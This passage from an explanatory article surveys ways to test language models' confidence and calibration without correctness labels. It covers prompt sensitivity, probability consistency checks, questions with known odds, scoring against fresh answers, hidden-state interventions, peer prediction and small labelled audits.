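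They then tested five methods on nine models. P(True) had the best average AUROC but depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. For one of GPT-4o's answers, it ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across ten versions of the instruction to answer. The model's stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven ways of asking for it. Token probability rescaled with labels ranked in the top two on both AUROC and Brier score but was less sensitive to changes in meaning than random numbers. Only P(True) and plain token probability were more sensitive than random numbers, and token probability also reacted to changes in punctuation.

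A method that always gives 60% confidence has perfect robustness and stability, so those measures are informative only alongside sensitivity. Sensitivity can mislead too, because different answers should sometimes get the same confidence. If a user is equally likely to mean either *Jungle Book* film, "Holloway" and "Johansson" should both get 50%, but a method that does this scores 0 on sensitivity. A method can also score well on sensitivity while giving the worse answer higher confidence, because the measure counts only the size of the difference.

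Xia and colleagues left out methods based on repeated sampling because their own measures compare several samples. A tester could still check the robustness of semantic entropy by computing it separately for each wording of a question. Ten wordings with ten samples each would require 100 answers per question.

### Probabilities that add up

A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.6 should give its denial 0.4. If it gives both 0.6, at least one number is wrong. Replacing both with 0.5 lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whether the claim is true or false. This improvement is tiny, and 0.5 may still be a poor estimate.

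*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten consistency rules to test forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Under one rule, if P implies Q, then P can't be more probable than Q. Under another, the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both P and Q.

They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could make from it for certain. Suppose a forecaster sells $1 bets at its own probabilities, 50 cents for a claim and 60 cents for its denial. If the forecaster also buys at those prices, a trader can sell it both bets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 later. In Paleka and colleagues' version, the prices move as the trader trades, which reduces the profit. For a claim with probability $a$ and a denial with probability $b$, the guaranteed profit is

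$$V = -2 \ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

For 0.5 and 0.6, this is about 0.01, the threshold for counting a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off from 1 by 0.1, it is about 0.057. A difference of 0.1 matters more near 0 or 1, where it can separate a chance of about one in ten from one in a hundred.

The main test covered eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. More coherent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. The correlation between coherence and Brier score exceeded 0.9 for some rules, such as the one on conditional probabilities, but was weak for others.

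However, a program that adjusted each forecast to agree with forecasts on related questions didn't make the forecasts more accurate. It improved coherence on the rules it used, but not on other rules. It seems that capable forecasters were more coherent, but that coherence wasn't what made their forecasts good.

The checks can therefore prove that a set of stated probabilities is faulty, but not that it is accurate.

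### Questions with known uncertainty

A tester who writes the questions can decide how uncertain the answer should be. For example, the tester might ask, "A bag holds seven red balls and three blue ones. If I draw one at random, what colour will it be?" The best guess is red, which has a 0.3 chance of being wrong. The table gives the right values for this question and two others, assuming that the model picks one answer and that the user is equally likely to mean either *Jungle Book* film.

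| Question | Chance that a specific answer is wrong | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a ball from the bag | 0.3 for "red" | 0 |
| Director of an invented film | 1 | 0 |
| Snake's voice, with no film named | 0.5 | 1 bit |

Adding irrelevant context should not change the answers to any of the three questions. Changing the bag to five red and five blue should raise the estimated error to 0.5, and naming the film should reduce the ambiguity to 0. These changes are more informative than single values because a score that starts too high may still change correctly.

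Repeated sampling can underestimate a model's error, as the bag question shows. A sensible model answers "red" every time because that is the best guess. Its answers agree completely, so the estimated error is 0 when it should be 0.3. Sampling would give a better estimate for a model that answered "red" in seven replies out of ten, but that model would guess right only 58% of the time instead of 70%.

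Asking a model about an invented film tests whether it makes up answers. The tester must check that no real film has that title, but doesn't need an expert to grade the replies. Deleting a detail from a question tests whether the model notices the ambiguity. Sadi and colleagues used incomplete questions of this kind and found that they barely changed how often models hedged. Question sets with known answer distributions extend the same approach to real facts.

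An uncertainty score that works on such questions may not work on natural ones. The prompt gives the odds for the bag, whereas uncertainty about Matthau's first movie comes from incomplete learned information about real films. A question about an invented title is closer to a natural one but still more extreme, because models usually have some information about the people and films that users ask about.

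A model can also learn to recognise the questions by their wording. Yona and colleagues warn of a shortcut in which the model hedges on rare names, and this would work perfectly on invented ones. Wording can also be informative in natural questions. In 9 of 11 factual tests, Ghosh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as their probes at the layer where the probes first became informative. Testers should run such a classifier as a baseline. If it separates the certain questions from the uncertain ones, a score that does the same may reflect only the wording.

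Failure on questions with stated odds is more likely to generalize than success. If a model states 95% confidence in "red" when the prompt gives different odds, there is little reason to trust its stated confidence when it has to work out the odds itself.

### Scoring confidence against a fresh answer

A tester can check faithful calibration with a single fresh answer to each question. Suppose the model gives an answer with stated confidence $c$. The tester puts the question again in a new conversation and sets $z$ to 1 if the fresh answer means the same, and to 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared error $(c - z)^2$, which is the Brier score with "the model repeats itself" in place of "the answer is right". If the model repeats the answer 60% of the time, the average score is

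$$0.6\,(1-c)^2 + 0.4\,c^2 = (c - 0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

This is lowest at $c = 0.6$, where it equals 0.24. Stating 90% gives 0.33 and stating 100% gives 0.40. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so 0.6 is the best number either way.

The 0.24 comes from the randomness of the fresh answer and would remain even if the stated confidence were perfect. In general it is $p(1-p)$ for an answer that the model repeats with probability $p$, so a more consistent model gets a better score without being any more faithful. Using two fresh answers removes this term, because if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, the product $(c - z_1)(c - z_2)$ averages exactly $(c - p)^2$. For a model that states 95% confidence in John Astin and names him 70% of the time, the average is 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 gap. The product is very noisy for one question and can be negative, so a tester needs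 to average it over many questions.

This approach also avoids a bias in scores based on the absolute gap between stated confidence and the share of matching samples. A model that gives an answer 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in it is perfectly faithful. But with ten samples, the share of matches differs from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, so chance alone lowers the model's score by that much.

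The fresh answers must come from a new conversation with the same sampling settings. If the model can see its earlier answer, it may repeat it.

A good score shows only that the stated confidence predicts how often the model repeats its answer, which isn't always what a developer wants. On the bag question, a model that always answers "red" gets an average penalty of 0.09 if it gives the correct confidence of 70%, and no penalty if it wrongly gives 100%. Developers have to decide whether stated confidence should be the chance that the answer is correct or the chance that the model will repeat it, because this test penalises a model for giving the first whenever the two differ.

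### Changing the internal state

A tester can keep the text the same, alter the model's hidden states and see whether its stated confidence changes with them. This checks that the confidence depends on the model's internal state and not just on the wording of the question. Liang and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention for validating uncertainty scores without labels.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own answer and asked it to choose a confidence category. The most important hidden state was at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. Pushing this state in a "high confidence" direction raised the stated confidence and pushing it the other way lowered it, but the same push one token later had no effect.

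They also copied the state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, which lowered the stated confidence even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying the state between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so the state carried information about confidence and not just about the answer's content. This position also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

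It is less clear that stated confidence follows the uncertainty that makes answers vary. Kumaran and colleagues also altered the state just before the answer, which determines the probabilities of its first token, but the stated confidence didn't change. Six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the state after the answer. The researchers conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. That may be a good way to detect mistakes, but it means stated confidence could differ from how often the model would repeat the answer.

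The signal may also contain little information about accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that pushing along a "stated confidence" direction could lower Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on math questions from 65% to 23% or raise it to 99%. In Qwen2.5 7B, that direction was almost at right angles to the one that best predicted accuracy. So a model's stated confidence can depend on its internal state and still reflect little of that state's information about errors.

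Such experiments need to control for a general tendency to agree. *The Value Axis* (2026) did this when testing Qwen3 on unfinished solutions to competition math problems. Pushing the hidden states in a positive direction made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether the solution would be correct. The same push made it say "yes" less often when the question was inverted, so the push changed the model's assessment of the solution, not only its tendency to say "yes".

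Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, count a model's report as introspection only if it uses internal information that can't be recovered from the input and the model represents its own state as a state, rather than merely reacting to it. They re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels just as well.

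Singh and colleagues also revisited a test in which experimenters add a concept to a model's hidden states and ask whether it detects the change. In the original experiments, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials, four open models often reported that their hidden states had been changed, which suggests that they detect something unusual but can't identify its source.

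Sampling temperature is a useful test case because the experimenter knows its exact value. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, across the range of actual settings. Another model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well. The same control would work for confidence. If a second model, given only the question and answer, predicts the first model's consistency as well as the first model does, the first model's stated confidence need not come from its internal uncertainty.

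*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the evidence that models have special access to their internal states as mixed. Hedging may not require full introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four criteria for an introspective report: it must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that influence must stay inside the model, and it must come from a representation of the state. A useful hedge needs the first two. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could report tampering whenever a hidden state exceeds some size, without any self-awareness. A similar rule that turned low internal confidence into "I'm not sure" would still serve readers well.

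The most direct test of faithful calibration would be to change how much the model's answers vary. If an intervention lowered the share of replies naming John Astin from 70% to 50%, the model's stated confidence in that answer should fall by the same amount.

### Scoring models against one another

Economists developed *peer prediction* for surveys and reviews in which nobody can check the answers. It scores each report by how well it predicts, or matches, someone else's report on the same item. One simple version rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts the agreement expected between reports on different questions. Two models that always say "sure" agree 100% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, so they score 0.

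Suppose half the questions are hard, and each of two models independently says "unsure" on 80% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Their reports on two unrelated questions match 50% of the time, so the score is the difference, 0.18. A model that hedged at random would score 0, so the test could detect random hedging without correctness labels.

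But the models are rewarded for anything they share, including bad rules. If both output "unsure" exactly when a question contains a rare name, and half the questions do, they agree every time and score 0.50. A shared shortcut therefore scores higher than honest but noisy judgment. Shared errors, which are common, also distort the score. If a second model also gives the wrong answer "The Gangster", the first is rewarded for expressing confidence in it.

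Models can also disagree for reasons other than uncertainty. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The models had the same instructions, but the average rank correlation between their scores was only 0.52. About a third of the variation came from some calls scoring higher than others across models. Another third came from some models giving higher scores than others across calls, and the rest from models scoring particular calls differently. A peer score would therefore penalise a model just for using the scale differently.

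The models' confidence ratings were tightly clustered, and two models agreed no more when both reported high confidence than when they didn't, which is evidence against relying on those ratings. Sentiment scores correlated at 0.85 between models but at only about 0.3 with an established measure based on word lists. Although the word lists can be wrong too, Boustanifar and Mansouri are right that agreement is necessary for a valid measure but not sufficient.

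Peer prediction is a poor test of faithful calibration because a model can be uncertain about something that every other model answers correctly. It should report that uncertainty even if doing so lowers its peer prediction score.

### What a small audit adds

A few hundred correctness labels can settle what these tests leave open, provided the tester chooses the answers at random. To estimate accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and no prior idea of its value, the number needed is

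$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

or 385 after rounding up. The number is about the same for ten thousand answers as for ten million. If the accuracy turns out to be 80%, the margin is four points.

The same 385 labels measure calibration much less precisely. Split evenly across ten confidence bands, they leave about 38 per band, so the margin of error in each band can reach 16 points. Using three or four bands is more realistic.

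An audit is often more useful if the tester samples each kind of answer separately. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 decisions by their automated graders, about 50 from each of four types. The people agreed with 97.5% of the decisions overall, above the 95% threshold set in advance. But all five mistakes came from the symbolic math grader, which was therefore right only about 90% of the time and made the models look slightly worse at math than they were.

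An audit of uncertainty scores is most useful for answers that a model repeats every time, because label-free tests are weakest there. If 200 random answers from that group are all right, the group's error rate is probably below 1.5%. If 17% are wrong, as in the most consistent group in Taparia and colleagues' trivia test, the audit would measure the error rate to within about five percentage points. At a rate of 17%, even the model's most consistent answers would be wrong often enough to reach the illustrative threshold of one in six for hedging.
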